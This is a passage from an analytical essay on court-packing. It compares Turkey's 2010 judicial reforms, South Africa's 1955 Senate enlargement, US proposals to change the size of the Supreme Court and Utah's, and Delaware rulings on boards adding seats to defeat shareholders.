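The amendment made the Constitutional Court's four substitute members regular members, so a circular from TÜRMOB (2011), the Turkish accountants' union, describes the court as growing from fifteen members to seventeen. Parliament filled the only two seats open that autumn, choosing one judge from three candidates put forward by the Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, and the other from three nominated by the heads of the bar associations.

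Bâli took this as evidence against packing, since the opposition had preferred the rules that produced the four substitutes. But the AKP may have needed only two seats. Cagaptay (2010), in *Turkey after the Constitutional Referendum*, counted seven members who already favoured the party and predicted that two more would make the court safe for it. If those seven were among the fifteen regular and substitute members, the majority formula also gives two (15 − 14 + 1 = 2), which would give the party nine of seventeen votes.

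Varol estimated a larger shift by looking at who would control each seat in the long run. Under the old rules, independent judicial bodies drew up the shortlists for six of the eleven seats. Varol assigned all six new seats to the political side, which turned a 6–5 balance in favour of the independent bodies into 11–6 against them. But by Varol's own account, only four of the five new shortlists would come from bodies friendly to the government, so 10–7 seems a fairer estimate. Either way, this balance would take years to reach, as incumbents left and were replaced under the new rules.

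According to Bölme and Özhan, the package also changed the threshold for banning a party or annulling a constitutional amendment to two thirds of the court's members. That meant twelve of the seventeen judges, so six could block either decision. If Cagaptay's count was right, the AKP had enough friendly judges to defeat another closure case or save another headscarf amendment even before parliament filled the two open seats.

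### Twenty-two seats on the council

The table shows who chose the council's regular members. Yegen's *Turkey Rolling Back the 2010 Reforms?* sets out the new rules. The number of substitutes also rose from five to twelve.

| Who chose the members | Before 2010 | After 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice minister and undersecretary, members by virtue of office | 2 | 2 |
| Court of Cassation and Council of State | 5 (president appointed from their nominees) | 5 (3 and 2) |
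| President, from law academics and lawyers | 0 | 4 |
| Justice Academy, which trains judges and prosecutors | 0 | 1 |
| Judges and prosecutors of the ordinary courts | 0 | 7 |
| Judges and prosecutors of the administrative courts | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 22 |

The two highest courts kept their five seats, but their share fell the most, from 71 per cent to 23 per cent. The government's share hardly changed. It had two of seven seats before, or 29 per cent, and Cagaptay expected it to have seven of twenty-two afterwards, or 32 per cent, counting the president's four appointees and the member from the Justice Academy, over which the justice minister had influence.

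A decision required twelve votes, so the government needed five of the ten members elected by judges and prosecutors. It controlled at most five of the council's fifteen new seats and had to win an election for the rest, whereas the parties that enlarged the Venezuelan tribunal and the Hungarian court filled all the new seats themselves.

The election took place in October 2010. Şener reports that critics accused the Ministry of Justice of influencing it and saw the winners as government favourites. Many of the winners were followers of Fethullah Gülen, a self-exiled cleric whose movement was then an ally of the AKP, and the result suited the party at the time. Yegen argues that the Constitutional Court helped Gülen's followers win when it struck out the one-candidate rule, because they could then vote as a bloc for a full list.

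### Packing, or the end of a closed circle

Defenders of the package said it opened up a judiciary that had been choosing its own successors. Bâli described the old system as a "self-perpetuating oligarchy" in which senior judges promoted people who thought like them. Junior judges would now have a say, and the justice ministry gave up its power to stop the council from acting by keeping the undersecretary away. The council previously could not meet without the undersecretary, but the new rules let it decide without anyone from the ministry.

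The old Constitutional Court was also hard to defend on liberal grounds. *Friends of the Court* (2024) points out that it was known for its restrictive approach to civil liberties when many other high courts were expanding them. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitutional Reform Package* said that the changes brought both bodies into line with their counterparts in democratic countries, and the European Union welcomed the amendments.

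The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, broadly agreed about the new council. In December 2010, its *Interim Opinion on the Draft Law on the High Council* called the council "formally a much more independent institution than its predecessor" (quoted in Şener). The word "formally" was sensible, because the commission could assess the rules but could not know who would organise the vote or how the winners would behave.

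Those who saw the package as court-packing asked why, if the aim was independence, the justice minister still chaired the council. They also distrusted a governing party that enlarged the court soon after losing important cases there. Andrew Arato, replying to Yegen's article, insisted that the purpose had been packing all along. Yegen had voted against the package but was less sure, because the records that might reveal the motive were not available. Arato answered that Roosevelt, Chávez and Orbán never announced that they were packing courts either, so people should not need an admission before drawing that conclusion.

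Both readings can be right. In *Judicial transformation in a competitive authoritarian regime*, Esen (2025) uses Turkey to argue that populist governments use the real faults of a judiciary as cover for taking it over. The old system was closed to outsiders, and the AKP and its allies took advantage when it was opened. Whatever the motive, a well-organised group could win most of the new elected seats at once.

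### From the council to the highest courts

In February 2011, four months after the council elections, parliament passed Law 6110. It created 137 posts for judges at the Court of Cassation, including six heads of new chambers, and 61 at the Council of State, including two heads of chambers. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Anayasa Mahkemesi Kararı* (2013) lists the posts. Gatestone Institute's *Parliament Approves Judiciary Reform*, citing the newspaper *Sabah*, reports that the Court of Cassation grew from 250 members to 387 and the Council of State from 95 to 156.

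An ordinary majority could pass this law because a statute set the size of both courts. The AKP had needed a referendum to enlarge the council from seven members to twenty-two, but once friendly members ran it, an ordinary law could give them nearly two hundred more court seats to fill. The council filled seats quickly. By October 2011 the Court of Cassation had 379 members in office, according to figures from the Council of Judges and Prosecutors (2011), so at least 129 must have been new.

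The newcomers needed some incumbents' votes to form a majority in either court. If all 137 newcomers at the Court of Cassation had voted together, they would have needed 57 of the 250 incumbents to reach a majority of 194 out of 387. At the Council of State, the 61 newcomers would have needed 18 of the 95 incumbents. In each court that is under a quarter of the incumbents, so the extra votes may not have been hard to find.

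The law also gave the newcomers an early say in running the Court of Cassation. *Bazı Kanunlarda Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun* (2011), published in the official gazette, Resmî Gazete, required the court to choose a new governing board within fifteen days of the new members' election. It also dropped the requirement that board members have served on the court for four years, so newcomers could join the board immediately. The new board then assigned each member to a chamber. Because chambers heard cases in panels of five, control over assignments could matter more than a majority of the full court.

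The government gave workload as its reason for adding judges, which was a good reason and a much stronger one than Venezuela's government had. A Turkish parliamentary document put the Court of Cassation's 2009 caseload at about 1.67 million files, including those at its prosecutor's office. The chambers alone had about a million, or roughly 4,000 for each of 250 members.

But workload can't explain why the court had to replace its governing board within fifteen days. There was also another remedy for the workload. Bianet's *"Judicial Reform Bill" Passed through Parliament* reports that Justice Minister Sadullah Ergin told parliament that new courts of appeal would soon take work from the highest courts.

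For years the Council of State had let trade unions and other groups bring cases about secularism even when the decision did not affect them directly. In July, within months of the enlargement, İHOP's *insan hakları için yasama, yürütme ve yargıyı izleme bülteni* (2011), a human rights bulletin, reported that the court had abandoned this rule. Such a ruling helps a government a lot because it stops these groups from challenging decisions that don't directly affect them. But this is only one ruling, and the old rule had critics.

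The two courts also elected five of the council's twenty-two members, so whoever controlled the council could use its appointments to the courts to gain those five seats at the next election. The reform's supporters had wanted to stop the courts and the council from choosing each other's members, but the same arrangement could return with different people.

### How the enlarged Constitutional Court voted

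Varol, Garoupa and Dalla Pellegrina (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Judicial Transformation in Turkey*, randomly sampled 200 Constitutional Court cases from 2007 to 2014. They estimated the court's ideological position over time and found that it changed after the amendments, with a clear break in 2010 and a conservative shift that grew in the following years. But the change in case outcomes was not statistically significant.

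A sample of 200 could easily miss a moderate effect. If half the cases came from each side of the break, and the court ruled against the government in about 30 per cent of them, the two rates would have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. The slow pace also makes sense, because only two seats were open in 2010 and the others were filled gradually under the new rules.

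Şener used far more data, nearly 27,000 individual votes from every annulment action against AKP laws from 2002 to 2016. In an annulment action, the president, the larger parliamentary groups or a fifth of members of parliament challenge a new law directly. Şener used the voting patterns to place each judge on two scales, one from liberal to conservative and the other measuring how strongly the judge defended the secular ideology of the republic's founders. A statistical model then estimated how likely a judge at any point on the scales was to vote against a law.

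After the 2010 amendment, that probability fell from 44 to 31 per cent for the most liberal judge and from 27 to 16 per cent for the most conservative. New conservative appointees can't explain this drop directly, because the comparison is between judges with the same estimated views before and after the amendment. Şener suggests that packing the court may have made every member more reluctant to oppose the government.

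However, the drop disappears when Şener leaves out unanimous rulings. It seems to come from cases in which the whole court agreed, presumably because unanimous annulments became rarer. Two extra votes make no difference in such cases. Incumbents may have become more cautious, or the opposition may have brought weaker challenges. The totals give some support to the second explanation. If the full court sat each time, it decided roughly 80 annulment questions a year before the amendment and 190 after it, and a party that challenges more than twice as much probably brings some weaker cases.

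The divided rulings show a more polarised court. When the majority upheld an AKP law in a divided case, the most liberal judge had a 41 per cent chance of dissenting before the amendment and a 73 per cent chance after it. Eight of the fourteen judges who joined after the amendment had degrees in social sciences instead of law. After 2010, judges without law degrees were less likely to vote against the government.

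Another of Şener's results weakens the usual case for the reform. Before 2010, judges more attached to the founders' ideology did not generally vote against the AKP more often in annulment actions, although the court had defended that ideology in a few famous cases. Judges' attachment to the ideology began to predict their votes only after the enlargement.

Later research covers a longer period. Aydin-Cakir's *Between Ideology, Strategy, and Polarization* examines 8,147 constitutional review cases from 2002 to 2024 and finds that judges' ideology mattered, but that political pressure and polarisation within the court affected how far they acted on it. *From an Illiberal Posture to an Anti-liberal Other* finds that before 2010 judges often diverged from the president who had appointed them. Afterwards they tended to side with that president, especially from 2017, by which time the AKP had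 been choosing judges for a decade.

### The council turns on the government

In December 2013 a corruption investigation reached four ministers. The government blamed Gülen's followers in the police and the judiciary, and called the investigation an attempted coup. It removed hundreds of police officers and tried to require investigators to inform the executive about such cases in advance. The HSYK, which critics had accused the AKP of packing three years earlier, declared this requirement unconstitutional. Erdoğan said "we made a mistake" in giving the council so much power.

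Because many of the council's members belonged to an organised movement with its own interests, they could defect together when the alliance broke, and spare seats gave the party little protection. Arato described the AKP's next task as unpacking the judiciary and packing it again.

The constitution set the council's composition, in an article the AKP had rewritten, so changing it required another amendment. The AKP first sought one, but the two largest opposition parties refused, according to Daily Sabah (2014). The party therefore changed what it could by ordinary law. The law dismissed the council's secretary general, inspectors and administrative staff, and gave the justice minister more control over the council's chambers and over discipline.

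The Venice Commission's president, Gianni Buquicchio, urged Turkey not to apply the law until the Constitutional Court had confirmed it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Venice Commission head warns Turkey about 'hasty' judicial bill*). The justice minister, Bekir Bozdağ, started making appointments as soon as the law took effect at the end of February 2014 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish government appoints new HSYK members as CHP applies to top court*).

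On 11 April the court ruled that the minister's new powers were unconstitutional, according to Al-Monitor (2014). The AKP had enlarged this same court in 2010, so any majority it gained there was not dependable. But the ruling was not retroactive, so the dismissed staff did not get their jobs back and the government kept what it had gained in the six weeks before the ruling.

In that autumn's council elections, the Court of Cassation and the Council of State voted first, three years after their enlargement. The government lobbied heavily, but they elected none of its candidates. Yegen describes the five winners as two people close to the Gülen movement, two social democrats and a nationalist.

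The government could count on seven members, as in 2010, and again needed five of the ten whom judges and prosecutors would elect. It backed a joint list of secularists, nationalists, social democrats and conservatives, united mainly by opposition to the Gülen movement. The list won eight of the ten seats. To regain the council, the AKP had allied with some of the groups whose hold on the judiciary it had set out to break in 2010. Voting for a full list of candidates, which the Constitutional Court had made possible, had first helped elect the people the government now opposed, and this time it helped the government against them.

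### Cutting seats and adding them back

Adding seats could not remove the judges whom the government now regarded as enemies. In 2016 the government instead used a new law to end the terms of members of both high courts. The law also reduced the Court of Cassation's civil chambers from twenty-three to twelve, according to a case before the Turkish Constitutional Court.

On 25 July, ten days after a failed coup attempt and amid mass dismissals of judges, the HSYK decided which former members could return. It chose 267 for the Court of Cassation and 75 for the Council of State, according to Bianet's *342 New Members Assigned to Supreme Court of Appeal, State Council*. The 2011 law had provided for 387 and 156 members, respectively. Shrinking the courts let the government remove judges without proving anything against them individually, because there were no longer enough seats for everyone.

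An emergency decree then enlarged the courts again. The council appointed 100 members to the Court of Cassation and 12 to the Council of State, with four more for President Erdoğan to choose. Sirikli's *Turkey*, a report for the Anadolu news agency, gives workload as the official reason. That had also been the reason in 2011, but it is harder to accept here because the courts had been cut in between.

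Another constitutional referendum, in April 2017, cut the council from twenty-two members to thirteen. It also cut the Constitutional Court from seventeen members to fifteen by removing the two seats reserved for military judges. Parliament now chooses seven of the council's members and the president chooses four, while the justice minister and the minister's deputy hold the other two seats. Judges and prosecutors, who had elected ten of the council's members before the change, no longer elect any.

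## When members are protected but their number is not

South Africa's constitution let Parliament take the vote from certain citizens only if two thirds of both houses, sitting together, agreed. In 1955 the government had about three fifths. The constitution protected those voters but left the size of the Senate to ordinary law, so the government enlarged the Senate until it had two thirds. Hungary's two-thirds rule failed because one party won that share of parliament in an election, which no South African party had done.

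The voters were about 40,000 people in the Cape Province whom South African law called Coloured, most of them of mixed descent. They voted on the same roll as white people. Section 35 of the South Africa Act of 1909, which served as the constitution, required the special majority for any law that disqualified Cape voters because of race. Section 152 required the same majority to change section 35 or section 152 itself.

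### The attempts before 1955

The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid. In 1951 it passed, by a simple majority in each house, a law moving Coloured voters to a separate roll. According to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*, the party argued that Parliament was sovereign and no earlier parliament could bind it. In March 1952 all five judges who heard the case in the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, declared the law invalid.

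Parliament responded by turning itself into a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the judges. The Appellate Division struck that down too, because the new court was only Parliament under another name.

Prime Minister D. F. Malan then tried to win over some of the opposition. His bill failed at a joint sitting in September 1953, and Papers Past's *Cape Voting Bill* reports that he was generally expected to divide the appeal court next and appoint friendly judges to a division for constitutional cases. According to Uys's *The Senate Farce*, Malan introduced a bill to split the court but withdrew it, and the government lost at another joint sitting in 1954. Malan resigned, and the new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, stopped looking for opposition votes.

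### The joint sitting

Strijdom's Senate Act of 1955 raised the number of senators from 48 to 89. It needed only simple majorities in the two houses, and the old Senate approved its own replacement by 24 votes to 15, according to *Senate Bill Passed* (1955), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The table uses the party strengths in *Upper House in Africa* (1955), which The Press published while the bill was before Parliament.

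| | Before the Senate Act | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government members of the House of Assembly | 94 of 159 | 94 of 159 |
| Government senators | 30 of 48 | 77 of 89 |
| Government votes in a joint sitting | 124 of 207 | 171 of 248 |
| Votes needed for two thirds | 138 | 166 |
| Result | 14 short | 5 to spare |

Some accounts give the government only 26 of the old senators, which would have left it 18 votes short.

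The new seats alone would not have been enough. For a two-thirds threshold, a party needs 2n − 3c new seats, which here is 414 − 372 = 42, but the Act added only 41. Even if every new senator had been loyal and every old one had stayed, the government would have had 165 votes of 248, one too few.

The government made up the difference by changing how senators were chosen. In each province, the members of the House of Assembly and the provincial council had elected senators by proportional representation, so the opposition won a share of the seats in most places. The Act gave all of a province's seats to the majority there. The government had enough support to win every seat in three of the four provinces, or 57 of the 65 provincial seats. It also nominated sixteen senators, twice as many as before, and held the four seats for South West Africa. The number of opposition senators fell from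 eighteen to twelve, while the Senate nearly doubled in size.

The new appointment rule would not have been enough by itself either. In a Senate of 48, winning every seat in those three provinces would have given the government 36 senators and 130 votes in a joint sitting, eight short of two thirds. If it had enlarged the Senate but kept proportional representation, it would have needed 52 of the 65 provincial seats, or 80 per cent, and it held 59 per cent of the House of Assembly. The government needed both the larger Senate and the new rule, just as both changes were needed in Venezuela in 2004.

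The Spectator's *Strydom's 'Precedents'* (1955) reports that the Interior Minister, Eben Dönges, cited as precedents Britain's creation of new peers in 1713 and the threats to create more in 1831 and 1911. The opposition leader, J. G. N. Strauss, replied that those disputes had set one house of Parliament against the other. South Africa's two houses agreed, and the government's obstacle was the special majority requirement. The Spectator added that the 1831 dispute was about giving more people the vote.

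Thirteen University of Pretoria lecturers who supported the governing National Party signed a petition against the plan, according to South African History Online's *separate representation voters amendment act commences*. But the party's members of Parliament voted for it.

The joint sitting met in February 1956. The Press' *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956) reports that an opposition amendment lost by 170 votes to 65. The leader of the small Labour Party called the sitting "a packed Parliament and a fraud". Parliament then validated the 1951 law and repealed the clauses that had protected Coloured voters. From 1958 those voters elected four members on a separate roll, and from 1970 they elected none.

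### Ten judges to one

Two Coloured voters, backed by the United Party, asked the courts to declare both the Senate Act and the 1956 amendment invalid. The government had prepared for this in 1955 by raising the number of appeal judges who would hear a constitutional case from five to eleven. Five judges had ruled against it unanimously in 1952, and a party with no votes on a body of five needs six new seats for a majority (5 − 0 + 1).

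In November 1956, in *Collins v Minister of the Interior*, the court upheld both laws by ten to one. According to the summary in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* (Horrell, 1956), the Chief Justice reasoned that the Senate Act gave the government its two-thirds majority without affecting anyone's right to vote. The second law did take away voting rights, but Parliament passed it as section 152 required. He concluded that because each step was lawful, the whole plan was lawful, whatever the government's motive.

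The voters had argued that section 35 implied some limit on Parliament's power to rebuild the Senate, because otherwise the section protected nothing. The court refused to read in such a limit. The constitution expressly let Parliament reconstitute the Senate, and its drafters had entrenched two subjects, voting rights in the Cape and the equality of English and Afrikaans, but not the Senate's composition. If the court had invented a limit, it would also have had to decide which later reforms of the Senate went too far.

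Justice Oliver Schreiner dissented. He accepted that Parliament could change the Senate, but he held that a Senate put together to produce a two-thirds majority at one planned joint sitting was not a house of Parliament within the meaning of section 152. He wrote that the result was as certain "as if the names of its members had been scheduled to the Act". Nobody seriously disputed that the Act's only purpose was to produce that majority.

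Schreiner's test is narrow. It would presumably have allowed a larger Senate whose members still had to win uncertain elections, or one that Parliament enlarged years before it had any use for the extra votes. A patient government could therefore have got past it. But the test addresses the weakness in the majority's reasoning, which allows a government to do something forbidden by dividing the work between two statutes. In 1952 the same court had looked behind the name "High Court of Parliament" to see what the body really was, and Schreiner was asking it to look at the new Senate in the same way.

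The enlargement of the court probably didn't decide the case. If six of the eleven judges were new, the other five still favoured the government by four to one. The Chief Justice, Albert Centlivres, sided with the government even though he had written the 1952 judgment against it. A full bench in Cape Town, which the government had not enlarged, had already unanimously dismissed the voters' claim. The extra judges were a precaution that the government turned out not to need, because its legal argument persuaded judges who had twice ruled against it.

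The South African case is more worrying for anyone who drafts such protections, because judges with a record of independence concluded that the text allowed what the government had done. In Venezuela, the enlarged court ruled on the lawfulness of its own enlargement, so a reader can blame the court.

The enlarged Senate embarrassed even its creators. A political columnist for *Die Burger*, a newspaper that supported the government, called it abnormal machinery. By 1959, when the government had 78 of 90 senators, Uys could find only two noteworthy things they had done, which were to supply the two-thirds majority and to help elect Hendrik Verwoerd as prime minister. The government had needed the extra senators for one vote. In 1960 Parliament cut the Senate to 54 members and brought back proportional representation, but by then the clauses that had protected Coloured voters were gone, and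 those voters did not return to the common roll.

### Nine justices by statute

The US Constitution gives federal judges similarly partial protection. Under Article III they hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress cannot cut their pay. But the Constitution does not fix the number of Supreme Court justices. Congress set it at six in 1789 and has changed it seven times, most recently in 1869, to nine.

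No legal rule prevented Congress from enlarging the Supreme Court when Franklin Roosevelt asked it in February 1937 to add up to six justices. Only three of the nine sitting justices reliably supported his economic programme, and six more appointees could have given him nine of fifteen. His party held more than three quarters of the Senate seats. Yet in July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it.

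That spring, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rebutted Roosevelt's claim that the court was inefficient. He wrote to a senator that the court was up to date and that more justices would slow it down, because more people would have to confer and agree. In late March the court upheld a state minimum wage law by five votes to four, and in April it upheld the federal law on trade unions. In May Willis Van Devanter, one of the most conservative justices, announced his retirement. Senators who had reluctantly supported the plan could now say it was unnecessary. The majority leader, Joseph Robinson, who had been holding the remaining votes together partly through personal loyalty, died in July.

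The justices voted on the minimum wage case in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the timing does not fit well with the common view that the threat changed the court's mind. They may still have felt the pressure of his landslide re-election in November. Roosevelt soon got his majority without new seats, and by the summer of 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine justices to ordinary vacancies.

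The plan's failure suggests that a strong convention can protect the number of members when the law does not fix it, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the convention held in a year when the court had stopped blocking the president, a seat had come free and the bill had lost its manager. The South African government faced large protests and some discomfort in its own ranks, but its members still voted for the Senate Act.

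### The 2026 amendment

Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to turn the convention into law in 2026. Andy Biggs of Arizona proposed a constitutional amendment requiring a court of "nine justices", according to CBS News' *House rejects GOP constitutional amendment to limit Supreme Court to 9 justices* (2026). The House voted for it by 212 to 206 on 2 September, but an amendment needs two thirds, which was 279 of the 418 votes cast, so the proposal fell 67 short. It would then have needed two thirds of the Senate and the approval of thirty-eight states.

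McNeil (2026) reports in *House fails to pass "partisan power grab by MAGA"* that every Republican who voted was in favour, and that Donald Davis of North Carolina was the only Democrat to join them.

The Democrats' main alternative is a court of thirteen justices, matching the number of federal courts of appeals. *9 justices on the Supreme Court or 13* (News From The States, 2026) describes how they renewed their calls for a larger court before the midterm elections. But members could oppose the amendment without supporting thirteen justices. McNeil quotes a campaigner who counted 66 House Democrats in favour of enlargement in 2023, far fewer than the 206 members who voted against the amendment.

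Biggs said that nine was not a magic number and that the point was to have a fixed one. That is a fair argument, but fixing the number also protects whichever majority holds the seats at the time, and in this case that was the conservative majority Democrats wanted to outvote. People would probably find it easier to agree on a fixed number before they know which side it will favour.

Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked whether eight justices could sit if the Constitution said that the court "shall be composed of nine justices". In 2016 the Republican majority in the Senate refused for most of a year to consider a nominee for Antonin Scalia's seat, and the court carried on with eight. A judge would probably read the amendment as fixing the number of posts and leave the quorum to statute, as now. A Senate majority could then still shrink the working court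 by keeping posts empty. To prevent manipulation by either adding members or leaving posts empty, a rule has to specify how many members there are, how many must be present and what happens when nobody fills a vacancy.

### Utah's two new seats

Many US states also let their legislatures set the number of justices. Utah's constitution is unusually explicit. It requires at least five justices on the state's Supreme Court and lets the legislature change the number by statute, as long as no sitting justice is removed. The legislature can therefore still dilute sitting justices' votes by adding seats.

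In January 2026 Utah's Republican legislature passed a bill, SB 134, that raised the number of state supreme court justices from five to seven, and Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, signed it at the end of the month. Supporters said it would help the court work more efficiently. Critics pointed to the timing. In 2024 the court had ruled unanimously that the legislature could not freely undo a redistricting reform that voters had passed. A lower court had since replaced the legislature's congressional map, and the legislature was trying to get that decision reversed.

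Defenders of the law replied that Republican governors had appointed all five sitting justices, so the party had no need to pack the court. This is a good answer to the charge that Republicans were taking seats from Democrats, but it doesn't settle the complaint, because the legislature had lost before those same five justices. A legislature can want more deferential judges from its own side, since a judge's party ties are a poor guide to loyalty, as Hungary's governing alliance found with István Stumpf.

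The arithmetic gives the defenders some further support. Two newcomers cannot outvote five united incumbents, and a legislature with no supporters among them would have needed six new seats. With only two new seats, it also needs the votes of two incumbents. The enlargement would therefore change the result only in closer cases, such as one the legislature would have lost by three votes to two and would now win by four to three.

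### Company boards

Courts in Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, have treated the same manoeuvre much more strictly. Shareholders elect a company's directors, but the company's rules often let the directors set the board's size and fill any new seats. A board that fears losing an election can therefore add members before the vote. Delaware's judges have struck down such enlargements even though the directors had the legal power to make them.

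The principle comes from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), in which directors moved an annual meeting to an earlier date to leave their opponents less time to campaign. The company's rules allowed the change, but the Delaware Supreme Court cancelled it, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The South African majority had decided nearly the opposite fifteen years earlier.

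*Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corporation* (1988) applied the principle to the number of directors. Atlas had seven directors, and its charter allowed up to fifteen. Their terms were staggered, so shareholders could not replace the whole board in one election. Blasius, which owned about 9 per cent of the shares, wanted Atlas to sell assets, borrow heavily and pay the money out to shareholders. It asked the other shareholders to add eight seats and elect its candidates to them. That would have given it a majority of eight to seven without removing any director.

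Blasius tried enlargement first. The day after receiving its proposal, the board expanded itself from seven seats to nine and appointed two new directors. The charter allowed at most fifteen directors, so Blasius could now elect no more than six of them, even if every other shareholder supported it.

Delaware courts ordinarily apply the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess directors who are honest, informed and free of conflicts of interest. Chancellor William Allen accepted that Atlas's directors had acted in good faith and believed that Blasius's plan would harm the company, but he still refused to apply the rule. Directors can make decisions about assets or debt, but they are the shareholders' agents and can't decide for them who sits on the board. If a board acts mainly to stop shareholders from electing a new majority, it must show a "compelling justification".

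The test allowed such acts if the board had a compelling justification, and Allen accepted that unforeseen cases might provide one. But the board's belief that shareholders were about to make a mistake was not enough. The board could spend company money to explain why Blasius was wrong, but it then had to let the shareholders vote. Allen therefore cancelled the two appointments.

*MM Companies v. Liquid Audio* (2003) went further, because the challenger was not about to win a majority through the seats up for election. Liquid Audio, a digital music company, had five directors with staggered terms. MM, a shareholder that wanted to change the company's course, nominated candidates for the two seats up for election in 2002 and proposed adding four more seats. About a month before the meeting, the board added two seats of its own and filled them. Shareholders then elected both of MM's candidates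 but did not approve its four extra seats.

MM's two directors would have needed one ally to win a vote on a board of five, but they needed two on a board of seven. The trial judge upheld the enlargement, partly because shareholders had still been free to elect whomever they liked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, finding that the board had acted mainly to reduce the two new directors' influence and that an election means little if the incumbents can dilute its result in advance. The compelling-justification test therefore covers an enlargement that weakens a minority as well as one that blocks a majority.

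The court also explained how the test fits with the one for other defensive measures, from the 1985 takeover case *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*. Under *Unocal*, directors must show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and responded proportionately. If their main purpose was to interfere with a contested election of directors, they had to show a compelling justification as part of that inquiry.

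Both tests depend on purpose, which the judges in *Collins* declined to examine and which a government can usually disguise as concern about workload. Delaware's judges have had some advantages in identifying purpose, because directors must give evidence, produce their documents and bear the burden of justifying their actions. The timing is also often revealing, as it was when Atlas's board acted within a day, and the directors cannot add judges to the court.

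The comparison with governments is limited, because directors owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, which the courts in these cases enforced. Legislators owe no similar duty to the judges whose votes they dilute, and can often say, as Strijdom's ministers did, that they are carrying out their voters' wishes.

In 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court merged the two tests in *Coster v. UIP Companies*. A board must now show that it faced a real threat, acted for a proper purpose and not to keep itself in office, and responded reasonably without preventing shareholders from voting effectively. The board in that case had added votes instead of seats. Two shareholders who each owned half the company had deadlocked, and one asked a court to appoint a custodian, an outsider with power to run the business. The board, which was allied with the other shareholder, sold new shares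 to a long-serving employee, leaving each of the three with a third of the company. This ended the veto of the shareholder who had gone to court, but the court upheld the sale because the custodian would have threatened the company's survival and the board had already promised the employee a stake.

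## Reasons to leave the number changeable

A rule against adding any votes would have prevented the share sale in *Coster*, which the court thought was justified. Public bodies can also have good reasons to grow, and a constitution that fixes their size blocks justified expansions along with unjustified ones.

### More work and more people to represent

Adding members helps a body handle a heavy workload if it divides its cases, as a court that sits in panels does. If every member hears every case, extra members tend to slow the work, as Chief Justice Hughes argued in 1937.

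The US Supreme Court works in this second way. Its workload has fallen from roughly 150 argued cases a year forty years ago to about 60 now, according to *Stopping the Snowball of Supreme Court Expansion* (Greenberg, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Greenberg accepts that the lower federal courts need more judges. Adding judges there is also less dangerous, since a trial judge who sits alone can't outvote anybody.

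Supporters of a thirteen-member court also point to the thirteen federal courts of appeals. Congress generally added justices as it created new regional circuits in the nineteenth century, when justices travelled to hear cases in those circuits. But justices stopped doing so more than a century ago. One supporter of packing, writing in The UnPopulist, calls the argument from circuits "particularly weak" and would rather admit to packing and defend it.

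An institution that really needs more members can add them without creating a new majority. Somin (2026), in *Assessing Non-Packing Rationales For Increasing the Size of the Supreme Court*, suggests enlarging the court in ways that roughly preserve its ideological balance, for instance through a law that takes effect only if the Senate confirms an agreed set of nominees. The court now has six conservatives and three liberals. If each side chose two of four new justices, the conservative majority would be eight to five. Adding two conservatives and one liberal would keep the ratio at exactly two to one, but a court of twelve can tie.

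Somin argues that anyone who says the court needs more justices but rejects such a compromise probably wants to pack it. Venezuela's governing coalition would have failed this test in 2004, because it said the court needed more justices to handle its workload while removing the two-thirds vote that had given the opposition a say in appointments.

Fair representation is a harder case. Supreme 13's *Frequently Asked Questions About Supreme Court Expansion* notes that Republican presidents have chosen fourteen of the nineteen justices since 1970, or 74 per cent, but held office for 57 per cent of that time. Four more Democratic choices would cut the Republican share to fourteen of twenty-three, or 61 per cent, so on these figures four new seats are about right. But the result depends heavily on starting in 1970. A count that began in 1933 would include Franklin Roosevelt's many appointments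 and show a much smaller imbalance.

Regular appointments would address the complaint without adding seats. If nine justices served staggered terms of eighteen years, a seat would open every two years and each president would fill two per term. Kastellec's online simulation of the court includes this reform. Greenberg notes that large majorities in both parties favour term limits, which is not true of enlargement, though many lawyers think term limits would require a constitutional amendment.

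### Repairing a captured body

If a party has captured the body, freezing the number of members protects that party's majority. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* warns that officials who remain aligned with a defeated government can obstruct its successor, as they have in Poland. If the law forbids both removing members and changing their number, the new government can only wait for terms to end, which may take a decade.

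It could try to remove the members instead, but European law makes that difficult. According to another article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, the European Union's Court of Justice allows exceptions to judges' security of tenure only if they are proportionate and have "legitimate and compelling grounds". Adding seats leaves every judge in place, so it can look like the gentler remedy.

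David Kosař wrote *Fixing the Hungarian Bench* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) in May, a month after Viktor Orbán lost power. He argues that packing a court in response to earlier packing must have a just cause and be proportionate. He and Šipulová, who had earlier compared court-packing around the world, borrowed this distinction from the ethics of war, which separates having a good reason to fight from fighting in an acceptable way. A government can therefore have a just cause for packing a court and still do it disproportionately.

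To judge proportionality, Kosař starts from what he calls the "paired effect", meaning that the repair should numerically counterbalance the earlier illegitimate packing. On the invented broadcasting board, the government turned a six-to-three defeat into a seven-to-six victory by adding four members. If its successor also adds four, the original majority wins ten to seven and regains its three-vote margin. Two new members would have been enough to win, so the paired effect allows more than the minimum, but it rules out adding ten. Kosař would sometimes permit a stronger response, for example where the earlier packing was combined with other attacks on the courts.

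Deciding what to count is harder on a real court. On Hungary's Constitutional Court, the paired effect would seem to allow Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, four new seats to match the four that Orbán's alliance added. But Tisza has already gained five seats through removals, so perhaps it should get no new ones. Anyone who regards every appointment under Orbán as illegitimate, though, could justify far more than four.

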